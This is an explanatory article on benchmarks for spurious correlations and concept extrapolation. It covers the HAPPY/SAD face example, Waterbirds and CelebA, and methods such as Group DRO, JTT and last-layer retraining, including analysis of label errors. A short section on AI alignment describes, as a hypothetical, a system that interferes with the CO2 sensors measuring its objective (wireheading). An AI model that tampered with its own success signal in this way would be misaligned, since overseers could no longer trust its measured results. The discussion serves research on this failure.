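# Benchmarks for spurious features and concept extrapolation

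## What these benchmarks ask a system to do

In machine learning, a spurious feature is a property that correlates with the right answer in the training data but that the designer does not want the system to use. A benchmark for spurious features is a set of test cases that break this correlation, so that a system relying on the wrong property gives wrong answers. Concept extrapolation is the broader aim of carrying a concept learned in one setting into another where its old definition no longer determines whether it applies. Most of the work uses image classifiers, programs that assign one of a few labels to a picture, and some uses agents that play simple video games.

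The company Aligned AI explains the problem with a toy example in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. A designer trains a classifier on photographs of faces. Every smiling face has the word HAPPY written across it and is labeled "happy", and every unsmiling face has SAD written across it and is labeled "sad". The classifier then receives a smiling face marked SAD. The right label is "happy" if the designer wanted to detect emotions and "sad" if the designer wanted to extract text. The training set would be the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which purpose the designer had.

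### Two features, four rules

The smile is feature A and the word HAPPY is feature B. Each can be present or absent, so there are four kinds of image. The training data include only images with both features and images with neither. A yes-or-no rule can label each of the two missing kinds either way, so four rules fit every training label.

| Rule | Smile, HAPPY | No smile, SAD | Smile, SAD | No smile, HAPPY |
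|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (expression) | happy | sad | happy | sad |
| B (text) | happy | sad | sad | happy |
| A and B | happy | sad | sad | sad |
| A or B | happy | sad | happy | happy |

Aligned AI's post considers only the expression rule and the text rule, and proposes that a human choose between them by labelling one conflicting image. One label isn't enough to choose among all four rules. If a person labels the smiling face marked SAD as "happy", that eliminates the text rule and "A and B", but the expression rule and "A or B" both remain, and separating them takes a label from the other empty cell. One label is enough in the post only because someone has already decided that two candidates matter. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Aligned AI, likewise says in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the podcast AXRP, that having only two models reflects a human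 judgement about which features are important.

More photographs of the same kind do not help. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the reason in general form. They define the ε-optimal set as all the classifiers whose expected loss on the training distribution is at most ε, where ε is some small number:

F^ε = { f in F : L(f) ≤ ε }

Here F is the set of classifiers that the learner could end up with and L(f) is the expected loss of f. The loss depends only on the kinds of image in the training distribution, so changing a classifier's answers in the two empty cells does not change L(f). All four rules therefore stay in the set however many images the designer collects. Holding back some images for validation does not help, since they come from the same two cells. In Bayesian terms, each new image is equally likely under every rule, so the odds between the rules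 stay at their prior values.

Lee and colleagues also built a version of the grid on a plane. The labelled points lie in the upper-left and lower-right quadrants, while the test points lie in all four. A vertical boundary fits the labels, as do a horizontal one and the slanted lines in between. When they trained a model with twenty outputs to fit the labelled points while disagreeing with each other elsewhere, the twenty boundaries together spanned the range of straight lines consistent with the data. There are four rules when somebody has already picked out two yes-or-no features, and the number grows quickly with more features.

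### The pull of the simpler feature

Training still ends with a single classifier, so something other than the labels must determine which one. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a model's parameters to minimise average error on the training data. According to Lee and colleagues, ERM tends to produce classifiers that rely on the most salient features. Training several networks separately and combining them does not fix this, because each network has the same bias towards simple functions.

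Roughly, each training step changes the network in response to the remaining error. A feature that the network can learn through small changes, such as bold printed letters, reduces the error early. Once the error is close to zero, training does little to make the network learn the harder feature, and the objective does not penalise the network for missing it. Aligned AI therefore expects a typical network to label an unsmiling face marked HAPPY as "happy", since the text is more prominent than the expression.

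Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) give a similar example with animals in *Concept Extrapolation*, a short primer. A classifier trained on wolves in snow and foxes on grass may learn to separate white from green, which is no use once the animals appear in new habitats. Lee and colleagues describe a medical example. In one chest X-ray dataset, many images of patients with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A standard classifier can learn to detect the drain. It then does worse on untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis would be most useful.

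A simple feature is not always spurious, though. If the designer of the face classifier had wanted it to classify by text, the bias towards text would have produced the right answer by luck.

### Terms and measures

The intended feature is the property the designer wants the system to use. In the emotion version of the example, the smile is intended and the word is spurious, while the reverse is true in the text version. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the designer's purpose.

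A group is one combination of label and spurious feature. In the emotion version, the four cells of the grid are the four groups. Researchers use groups because a classifier with high average accuracy can still fail completely on some of them. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 faces, 950 follow the training pattern and 25 fall in each of the two conflicting cells. A classifier that responds only to the text has an average accuracy of 95%, but it gets every conflicting face wrong, so its worst-group accuracy (the accuracy on the group where it does worst) is zero.

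The correlation between two features is incomplete if some labelled training examples break the pattern, and complete if none do. An incomplete correlation provides evidence against the spurious rule, but ERM can fail to use it. The experiments in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) used networks with more than enough parameters to fit their training data. These networks reached near-perfect training accuracy even on the worst groups, which contained the exceptions to the pattern, but still did badly on new examples from those groups.

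*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) points out that most earlier methods handle incomplete correlations by giving more weight to the exceptions. A complete correlation has no exceptions, so the learner needs another source of information, usually unlabelled target data, which are examples from the new situation. For example, a set of unlabelled faces that includes some smiling ones with the text SAD shows that expression and text can differ, but not which of the two the designer cares about.

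Unlabelled data also narrow down which features are worth separating. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes a task built from handwritten digits, where a zero above a zero is labelled "zero" and a one above a one is labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could equally use the upper-left curve of either zero, or any of hundreds of other fragments. Separating the top digit from the bottom one is useful if the unlabelled images contain many zeros above ones and ones above zeros, while a different division is useful if they contain digits whose left and right halves do not match.

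The mix rate is the share of target examples on which the competing features disagree. At a mix rate of 10%, a set of 1,000 unlabelled faces contains 100 conflicting ones. These could all conflict in the same way, for example as smiling faces marked SAD. A low mix rate generally makes the task harder because the learner gets fewer examples on which the features disagree.

### The formal problem

Daniels and colleagues state the task as follows. Let x be an input, such as an image, and let C(x) be the label that the intended human concept gives it. There is a source distribution S, from which the learner gets labelled examples, and a target distribution T, from which it gets inputs only. On S the concept and the labels always agree. Concept extrapolation is the problem of using these two sets of examples to find a classifier f with the smallest possible error on the target:

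error(f) = P_T[ f(x) ≠ C(x) ]

P_T is the probability for an input drawn from T. The learner cannot estimate this quantity directly, because it never sees C(x) on the target. It can estimate the error on S, but that number may be very different.

Now suppose there are several concepts C₁, …, C_F, where C₁ is the intended one. They all agree on S, and every pair of them disagrees on some part of T. This is complete correlation, and the examples can't distinguish C₁ from the other concepts. Daniels and colleagues therefore set an intermediate goal, which they call diverse generalisation. The goal is to learn F classifiers f₁, …, f_F, one for each concept, and minimise the sum of their errors.

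error(f₁, …, f_F) = Σᵢ P_T[ fᵢ(x) ≠ C_π(i)(x) ]

The symbol π stands for an unknown matching between classifiers and concepts, needed because the learner cannot know which of its classifiers is the wanted one. For the faces, a text classifier followed by an expression classifier is as good as the reverse order. The mix rate is the probability under T that at least two of the concepts give different labels.

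Choosing among the learned classifiers is a separate step, called disambiguation, and it requires information from outside the original data. Lee and colleagues give the example of cows photographed on grass and camels photographed on sand. If a learner has both an animal classifier and a background classifier, the true label of a single cow in the desert is enough to choose between them. Daniels and colleagues also allow the wanted classifier to be some function of the learned ones. The simplest example is "A and B", which can be computed from good classifiers for the smile and the word without further training.

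### Where the interest from AI alignment came from

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values, are interested in these benchmarks largely because of an idea that Armstrong named "model splintering" in 2020. Concept extrapolation is the proposed remedy for model splintering, which happens when the features or concepts used to define a goal break down in a new situation.

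Franklin and colleagues argue that almost every human concept outside mathematics is a label for a bundle of correlated features, and so can splinter. Their main example is death. Before the twentieth century, people could define it as the heart stopping, since permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain reliably followed. Franklin and colleagues imagine a police AI that was trained on that definition and arrests heart-transplant surgeons. Doctors have since adopted brain death as the definition, and would have to change it again if they learned to reconstruct brains.

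The primer uses the term "value splintering" when the concept that breaks is a goal or a value. For example, an AI system whose objective is a low carbon dioxide reading from a network of sensors could interfere with the sensors. This is a form of wireheading, in which a system takes control of the signal that measures its success. Armstrong presents the HAPPY and SAD faces as a toy model of the same failure, in which a system learns its reward from the images and then becomes able to change the text on them.

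Aligned AI's post acknowledges that its face benchmark is far removed from the problem that motivates it. The long-term hope is an agent that acts in the world, finds that its training does not settle what to do next, and asks a human. The benchmark replaces the agent with an image classifier, and continual learning with one round of retraining on unlabelled pictures.

### Three different tests

A designer can build at least three different tests on the same grid, and a good result on one says little about the others.

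Some benchmarks test whether a system learned the intended rule. The designer fixes the right answer in advance and scores one classifier, usually by worst-group accuracy. This is the standard use of Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is the spurious feature. When the spurious and intended features are perfectly correlated in the training data, a good score is hard to interpret, because the network may have picked the intended feature only because it was simpler.

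Some benchmarks test whether a system can produce a classifier for every candidate rule the designer has named. The designer scores several classifiers and treats none of the named rules as a mistake. HappyFaces, the dataset that Aligned AI built from its toy example, requires both an expression classifier and a text classifier. People chose these two candidates before any training began. Getting classifiers to disagree is not enough to pass, because Daniels and colleagues warn that classifiers can disagree over unrelated features while still fitting all the labelled data.

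A system could be asked to detect that a case is ambiguous. Novelty is a poor guide to this. A car in a new colour is still obviously a car, as Armstrong remarks. A smiling face marked SAD is ambiguous, although only the combination is unfamiliar. Lee and colleagues come fairly close to a detector when they rank unlabelled images by how much the learned classifiers disagree and request labels for the top few. But they schedule that request beforehand and train the classifiers to disagree, so the disagreement is weak evidence that a designer would find the case unclear. The HappyFaces score also takes the ambiguity as given. Aligned AI's stated ultimate aim is a method that could detect ambiguity from a single image, or even from an image that the system only predicts it might see.

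## Waterbirds: bird species against background

The photographs in Waterbirds are composites. The kind of bird is the intended feature, and the background is the spurious one. The two are correlated, but 240 of the 4,795 training images break the pattern. Shiori Sagawa and three colleagues built the dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, and researchers still use it routinely in 2026.

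### Construction

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of photographs of 200 species with a pixel-level outline of every bird. Sagawa and colleagues sorted the species into waterbirds and landbirds, cut each bird out along its outline, and pasted it onto a photograph from Places, a collection of scenes. The waterbirds are the seabirds (albatrosses, auklets, cormorants, frigatebirds, fulmars, gulls, jaegers, kittiwakes, pelicans, puffins and terns) and the waterfowl (gadwalls, grebes, mallards, mergansers, guillemots and the Pacific loon). Every other species is a landbird. Water backgrounds show an ocean or a natural lake, and land backgrounds show a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest.

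In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The four groups differ greatly in size, partly because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives the four sizes but assigns them to the wrong groups, which would make most of the training birds waterbirds. The table below assigns them to match the 95% split and the 56 waterbirds on land that Sagawa and colleagues report. Its last column shows how an ordinary ERM network performed on each group in *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021).

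| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Accuracy of a background-only rule | Accuracy of ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% | 72.6% |

Unlike the training set, the validation and test sets split both waterbirds and landbirds evenly between land and water backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues did this because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. The validation set is a random fifth of CUB's training photographs, about 1,200 images, and the test set has 5,794. Regenerating the images can produce a slightly different dataset because of random seeds, as *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) notes of its own copy.

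### A classifier that uses only the background

A rule that labels every water scene "waterbird" and every land scene "landbird" classifies both large groups correctly but misclassifies both small ones.

average accuracy = (3,498 + 1,057) / 4,795 = 95.0%

worst-group accuracy = 0%

The rule would be right on only half the test images, because their backgrounds are evenly split. Its average accuracy is still 95.0% because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training set. Other researchers mostly use the same weighting.

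The ERM network in the table has a weighted average accuracy of 97.3%, just over two points better than a rule that uses only the background. Average accuracy is misleading here because the three remedies described below average between 93% and 95%, slightly worse than the background rule. Worst-group accuracy separates the methods clearly. It also shows that ERM does not rely on the background alone, or it would get close to 0% on the small groups instead of about 73%.

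### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) is the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested when they introduced the dataset. Every training image needs a group label, so the learner gets the background type as well as the bird type. Under ERM, the 56 waterbirds on land get only 1.2% of the weight. Group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

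θ_DRO = argmin_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, n_g is the number of training images in group g, and ℓ is the loss on one image.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it draws an example from one group, raises that group's weight by more if the loss is high, and rescales all the weights to sum to one. It then updates the network in proportion to the group's weight. A group that the network gets wrong therefore keeps gaining weight until its loss falls.

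This method does not work well by itself on large networks. Sagawa and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, pretrained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. With default settings, the network fitted even the exceptions, so the training loss was near zero in every group and the method had almost nothing left to reduce. Worst-group accuracy on the test set was 76.9%, compared with 60.0% for ERM.

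They then raised the penalty on large weights to 10,000 times its default value, so that the network could no longer fit all the training data. Under ERM, the network fitted the rare group poorly, and accuracy on the worst group fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% on the test set. Group DRO reached 84.6% on the test set. A further adjustment adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the researchers tune. The added term is larger for small groups because they are easier to memorise without learning anything general, and it is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. With this adjustment, Group DRO's worst-group test accuracy rose to 90.5%.

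After a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy was 91.4% for Group DRO and 63.7% for ERM. Most of this 28-point gain probably comes from the group labels and not from the worst-case objective, because sampling the four groups equally often gave 88.0% in the same comparison, a gain of 24 points over ERM.

### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT) needs group labels only for the validation set, which avoids the expense of labelling the background of every training image. It relies on the fact that a briefly trained ERM network tends to learn the common pattern first and get the exceptions wrong.

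Liu and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds for 60 passes through the data and collected the training images that it misclassified. They then trained a second network from scratch, with each of those images appearing 100 times in the dataset and every other image once. The second network's worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for their ERM baseline. This closes three quarters of the gap between that baseline and the published Group DRO result.

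Liu and colleagues also used the group labels afterwards to see which images the first network had misclassified. The errors included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). These made up 19.1% of the error set, which implies a total of about 257 images. By the same arithmetic, roughly 136 of the 257 were waterbirds on water, which follow the pattern. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first network misclassified them because all waterbirds together are only 23% of the training set.

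JTT gives more weight to the rarer label as well as to exceptions to the spurious correlation. The extra weight on the rarer label contributes to its performance. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. The particular images seem to matter very little, since replacing each one with a random image from the same group gave 86.0%.

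### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues suspected instead that ERM networks already recognise the birds but give the background too much weight in the final decision. To check this, they trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on data with the usual 95% correlation and tested it on birds against plain grey. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained only on grey images got 95.5%, so the first network could tell the birds apart almost as well.

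Their remedy is Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which leaves nearly all of the network alone:

1. Train the whole network on the training set with ERM, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a label.
3. Take a subset of the validation set with equally many images from each group. All images from the smallest group stay in, which leaves somewhat over 500 in total.
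4. Fit a new last layer on that subset by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
5. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9%, compared with 74.9% for the ERM network it started from. Its first stage uses no group labels. However, DFR uses the validation group labels to choose the strength of the penalty and, unlike JTT, also trains on them.

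Some of the features that DFR recovers may come from ImageNet pretraining rather than from training on Waterbirds, because ImageNet contains many photographs of birds. Kirichenko and colleagues found similar effects without pretraining, but on other datasets.

| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Worst-group accuracy | ERM in the same study | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
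| Group DRO | Yes | Yes, to choose settings | 91.4% | 63.7% | 93.5% |
| JTT | No | Yes, to choose settings | 86.7% | 72.6% | 93.3% |
| DFR | No | Yes, to choose settings and fit the last layer | 92.9% | 74.9% | 94.2% |

The ERM column varies by 11 points, although all three groups of researchers used a pretrained ResNet-50. They tuned the baseline differently, so the gains over ERM are not comparable across rows.

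### How model selection reveals the spurious feature

Someone has to choose among many trained networks. Liu and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalties and lengths for the first stage, and could also stop the final training at any of up to 300 passes. From all these candidates they kept the one that did best on its worst validation group:

chosen network = argmax_h min_g accuracy_val(h, g)

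Here h ranges over the candidates and g over the four groups.

Suppose the choice is between two networks. One recognises birds and is right 90% of the time in every group, while the other relies entirely on the background. On a random sample of the training distribution, the background network is more accurate, with 95% against 90%. On the group-labelled validation set, its worst-group accuracy is 0%, against 90% for the bird network. The networks and their training data are the same in both comparisons. The ranking reverses because a person has marked the background as something that should not matter. A designer who wanted to classify scenes could label the same validation images by background, and the same procedure would then pick the background network.

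The validation set contains a lot of this information, because half of its images, about 600, show a bird on the "wrong" background with the correct label. The training set has 240 such images. The validation labels are in effect several hundred human answers that disambiguate the bird from the background, in the same sense as for the HAPPY and SAD faces.

Liu and colleagues measured how much the choice of validation metric matters by tuning JTT and two other methods that use no group labels in training, first for average validation accuracy and then for worst-group accuracy. The other two methods are CVaR DRO, which concentrates on the fraction of images with the highest loss, and Learning from Failure, which trains a deliberately biased network and gives more weight to the images that are hard for that network.

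| Method | Worst-group accuracy, tuned for average | Worst-group accuracy, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% |

When tuned without group labels, JTT lost 24 points and fell below plain ERM's 72.6%. The comparison is not quite fair, because Liu and colleagues had tuned the ERM network for its worst group. But it suggests that a method's gains can come more from how researchers select the final network than from its training procedure.

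With a tenth of the labeled validation set, 119 images, JTT still reached 86.9%, and only about 14 of those images would have been waterbirds on land. With a twentieth, it dropped to 76.0%. It makes sense that so few labels were enough if they mainly serve to choose between two features the networks can already use, since that takes far fewer examples than learning a feature from scratch.

Hiding the group labels would not fully solve the problem. A classifier that uses only the background would get half the images wrong on an evenly split validation set, so plain accuracy would also reveal the flaw. Sagawa and colleagues balanced their validation set to compare methods under stable settings, and they acknowledge that in a typical application it would be as skewed as the training data. A skewed validation set of the same size would have about 14 waterbirds on land, so each one would change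 that group's accuracy by seven percentage points.

Using group labels for tuning is not a fault if the user already knows that backgrounds can mislead a model. Kirichenko and colleagues reasonably argue that anyone who has group labels should train on them instead of saving them for tuning. But needing these labels weakens the claim that a method like JTT discovers the intended feature, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, somebody must still be aware of the spurious correlation and define the groups accordingly.

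### Defects in the images and labels

Some of the birds seem to be in the wrong class. The Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee are songbirds and are not on the list of waterbirds that Sagawa and colleagues describe. Yet *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) includes all three among the 36 "seabirds" of a related task, and a table in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) marks them as water species. The likely cause is a careless text search for "tern", a bird on the list whose name also appears within "Eastern" and "Western".

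If the original Waterbirds labels have this error, as the repeated pattern suggests, it affects about one "waterbird" image in fifteen, because CUB has about 59 photographs per species and three species come to roughly 177 images. A person who knew birds well would then score only about 93% on the waterbird groups. A network could score higher by learning from the training labels that towhees count as waterbirds, so some of the last few points on the benchmark would come from learning the mistake.

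CUB also has labeling errors. For *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a study of classifiers that tell similar species apart, researchers obtained corrected labels for CUB and removed 119 images of species outside CUB's 200. These errors probably affect Waterbirds less than this number suggests, because a gull mislabeled as another species of gull is still correctly labeled a waterbird.

Some images have no single correct label. *MaskTune* (2022) describes images labeled "landbird" that contain both land and water birds, and it provides a corrected version of the dataset. Backgrounds can also be mixed, since a photograph of a lake may include a wooded shore. Group DRO has to treat such a scene as entirely water, although the network may respond to the trees. A landbird in that scene then counts as an exception to the usual pairing of bird and background, even though the trees may make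 it easy to classify.

Pasting creates unrealistic images, such as gulls in bamboo forests and birds whose lighting doesn't match the scene. Sagawa and colleagues pasted the birds in all four groups, so a visible seam alone does not reveal the label. The seam could still make the task easier than it would be with natural photographs, because a sharp edge shows where the bird is. A cut-out may also keep traces of its original surroundings, such as the waterline on a swimming duck, which would help a network classify the bird by something other than the bird itself. The size of both effects is an open question.

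### Results in 2025 and 2026

The results for Group DRO, JTT and DFR above date from 2019 to 2022, but the ResNet-50 setup is still in use. In July 2026, *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* listed worst-group accuracies of 91.6% for Group DRO and 92.3% for DFR with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, both within a point of the original figures. In the original Group DRO experiment, the limited number of test images alone created an uncertainty of 1.1 points, so beating these baselines by half a point is weak evidence that a new method is better.

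Researchers have become more open about which methods use group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts its baselines into those that use group labels in training (Group DRO), those that use them only in validation (including JTT and DFR) and those that use none. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (October 2026) marks in its results table whether each method uses group labels in training or validation, and highlights the best scores among methods that need them only in validation. This makes comparisons fairer, but even these methods depend on some information about the background.

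Scores for the same method can differ widely between papers. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports 82.2% for Group DRO on the usual training groups, about nine points below the figure published a month later, and 27.6% when the exceptions are removed from the training set. Newer networks can also do poorly on Waterbirds. The untreated vision-language model CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 51.3% in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026). A high rank on Waterbirds does not guarantee a high rank elsewhere. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that DFR came first on Waterbirds but second to last on NICO++, another image benchmark.

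## CelebA: hair colour against gender

CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and the benchmark task is to classify whether the person in each photograph is blond. Hair colour is the intended feature, and gender is spurious because very few people labelled "blond" are also labelled "male". Sagawa and colleagues used this task alongside Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. It is still common in 2026, and both *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) and *SAGE* (2026) test new methods on the same four combinations of hair colour and gender.

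### The photographs and the groups

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) built CelebA for *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, a study of programs that describe faces. A professional labelling company marked every image as true or false for forty attributes, including "Blond Hair", "Male", "Smiling" and "Oval Face". *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) describes the labellers as paid adult participants. The dataset comes with a standard split by person, so no celebrity should appear in both the training and test sets.

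*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) gives the size of each group in all three data splits.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

Women make up 94% of the blond people in the training set but only 52% of the others. As *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) points out, only the blond class is correlated with gender. This makes gender a much weaker shortcut than the background in Waterbirds, which gave the right answer 95% of the time. A rule that calls every woman blond and every man non-blond does far worse:

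(22,880 + 66,874) / 162,770 = 55.1%

Labelling everyone as not blond would be right 85.1% of the time. Using gender instead of hair would not improve on that, but using gender as a hint can help a network when the hair is hard to judge. In the training set, the odds of being blond are about 1 to 3 for women and 1 to 48 for men. By Bayes' rule, a classifier that minimises average error should therefore require about fifteen times as much evidence from the hair to label a man blond as to label a woman blond.

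### Results from 2019 to 2026

With default settings, ERM had an average test accuracy of 94.8% but recognised only 41.1% of the blond men. Group DRO also recognised 41.1%. As on Waterbirds, Group DRO needed a stronger penalty on large weights, which raised its accuracy on blond men to 86.7% but lowered ERM's to 37.8%. Sagawa and colleagues then searched a wider range of settings and got the results below. The last column converts the worst-group accuracies into numbers of photographs.

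| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Blond men correct, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.9% | 47.8% | 86 |
| Sampling the groups equally | 92.9% | 83.3% | 150 |
| Group DRO | 92.9% | 88.9% | 160 |

The scores for equal sampling and Group DRO differ by only ten test photographs. Because the test group is small, Group DRO's score has an uncertainty of 2.3 points, about twice as much as on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues could make more Waterbirds images by pasting birds onto backgrounds, but they could not produce more photographs of blond men.

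Group DRO's score has hardly changed since 2019. In October 2026, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* listed it at 89.3%, with an average accuracy of 92.6%. The difference from the 2019 score amounts to less than one test photograph. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.3% in 2022 by retraining only the last layer.

Other scores are harder to compare. Group DRO with full group labels got 80% in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, nine points less than in the original experiment. Some researchers also change the training data. *HSFM* (2026) uses one version with equal numbers of blond and non-blond people, and another with 5,000 blond women, 5,000 non-blond men and 100 people in each of the other two groups. In the second, gender alone predicts hair colour correctly for 98% of the training images, so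 the shortcut is much more like the one in Waterbirds.

### A correlation that nobody built

Unlike the correlation in Waterbirds, the one in CelebA was already in the photographs, so researchers can't simply change one feature and keep the other fixed to test its effect. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026), an audit of the dataset, notes that the people pictured are public figures, so the images reflect how the media present men and women.

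Many other things vary with gender. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) separately tests seven attributes as possible shortcuts for blond hair: male, no beard, heavy makeup, lipstick, young, pale skin and big nose. It finds gaps between worst-group and average accuracy for several of them. *Attention IoU* (2025) mentions hair length and the visible area of hair. Lighting can also change how blond someone looks. None of these three is among CelebA's forty labelled attributes, so researchers can't form groups by them without labelling the images again.

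This makes ERM's errors on blond men hard to explain. The network may be responding to gender, it may do worse when short hair leaves fewer pixels of hair, or the blond men in the data may have darker hair than the blond women. Sagawa and colleagues showed how much the attributes overlap by hiding the "Male" label from Group DRO and giving it "Wearing Lipstick" instead, along with four distractors such as "Eyeglasses". Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was still 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender label and 37.8% for ERM. The substitute labels gave 84% of the gender label's improvement over ERM, so the success of Group DRO with gender labels does not prove that the ERM network was using gender itself.

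*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) calls gender arguably the most complex spurious feature among its datasets, because a network has to combine many simpler cues to recognise it. Hair colour is simpler, so the spurious feature is probably the harder one here, unlike in the HAPPY and SAD faces. ERM still misses about half of the blond men, so a bias towards simple features can't be the whole explanation. The rarity of blond men in the training set probably matters more.

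### How reliable the blond labels are

Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) point out in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* that the dataset's creators never explained how the labelling company assigned the attributes or how consistent its labels were. They tested the labels' consistency in two ways.

Two annotators independently labelled 1,000 random CelebA images. They disagreed about blond hair on 101 images, compared with 23 for "Male" and 3 for "Eyeglasses". They also disagreed about brown hair on 284, so some of the disagreement about blond hair probably comes from the difficulty of telling it from light brown.

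Wu and colleagues then looked for the same photograph appearing twice in the dataset, for example with different brightness. They found 5,068 such pairs, and the original labels contradicted each other about blond hair in 112 of them. That is only 2.2%, but most of the pairs show people who are obviously not blond. The pairs contain 1,606 images with a "blond" label, and every contradictory pair contains exactly one of these:

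112 / 1,606 = 7.0%

So about one "blond" label in fourteen has a duplicate with the opposite label.

In *MAAD-Face*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) had three people check 50 images with a "blond" label and 50 without one. The evaluators agreed with the original label 94% of the time in both sets. Terhörst and colleagues warn that such small samples are only a rough guide. The results are even less reliable for blond men, since a random set of 50 blond people from CelebA would contain about three men. Wu and colleagues estimated error rates for the twelve attributes that their annotators labelled most consistently, which did not include blond hair.

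Labelling errors may make up a larger share of the blond men than of the blond women. Suppose the labellers mistakenly call 0.5% of non-blond people blond, whatever their gender. In the test set, about 49 of the 2,480 women labelled blond would then be errors (2%), as would about 38 of the 180 men labelled blond (21%). The share is so much larger for men because non-blond men far outnumber blond men.

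### How wrong labels limit the score

Let e be the share of the 180 "blond men" who are not really blond, and let a be the probability that a classifier judges a person's hair correctly. If the labelling errors are random, the classifier's measured accuracy on this group is

score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The first term covers people with the right label whom the classifier judges correctly. The second covers people with the wrong label whom the classifier also misjudges, and these count as successes. A perfect classifier has a = 1, so its score is 1 − e.

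If e is 7%, as the duplicates might suggest, about 13 of the 180 labels are wrong and a perfect classifier would score 93%. One that classifies 95% of people correctly would score 88.7%, almost the same as Group DRO's 88.9%. More than half of Group DRO's apparent errors could then be label errors. But e could be lower than 7%, because the "blond" label is correct in some of the contradictory pairs, or higher, because two duplicates can share the same mistake.

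With e at 21%, a perfect classifier would score 79%, and several methods already do better. Either the labellers make fewer mistakes than in the 0.5% example, or the networks have learned to imitate some of them. Imitation is quite possible, given what Wu and colleagues found for another attribute. About 21% of the images labelled as not having the mouth slightly open were mislabelled. Networks trained and tested on the original labels had an accuracy of about 94%, but when Wu and colleagues corrected only the test labels, accuracy fell to about 85%. The formula therefore gives a ceiling only for random errors, since a network can exceed it by learning the mistakes that labellers make consistently.

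*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) reports a worst-group accuracy of 89%. It attributes the remaining errors to label noise and gives examples of blond people labelled "non-blond". Its method, Group DRO and last-layer retraining are quite different, yet their results are all within a point of each other. Label errors that limit all three could explain this, but with only 180 images in the test group, it could also be coincidence. Researchers choose their settings using the 182 validation images of blond men, which presumably have similar label errors.

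### When gender is the label

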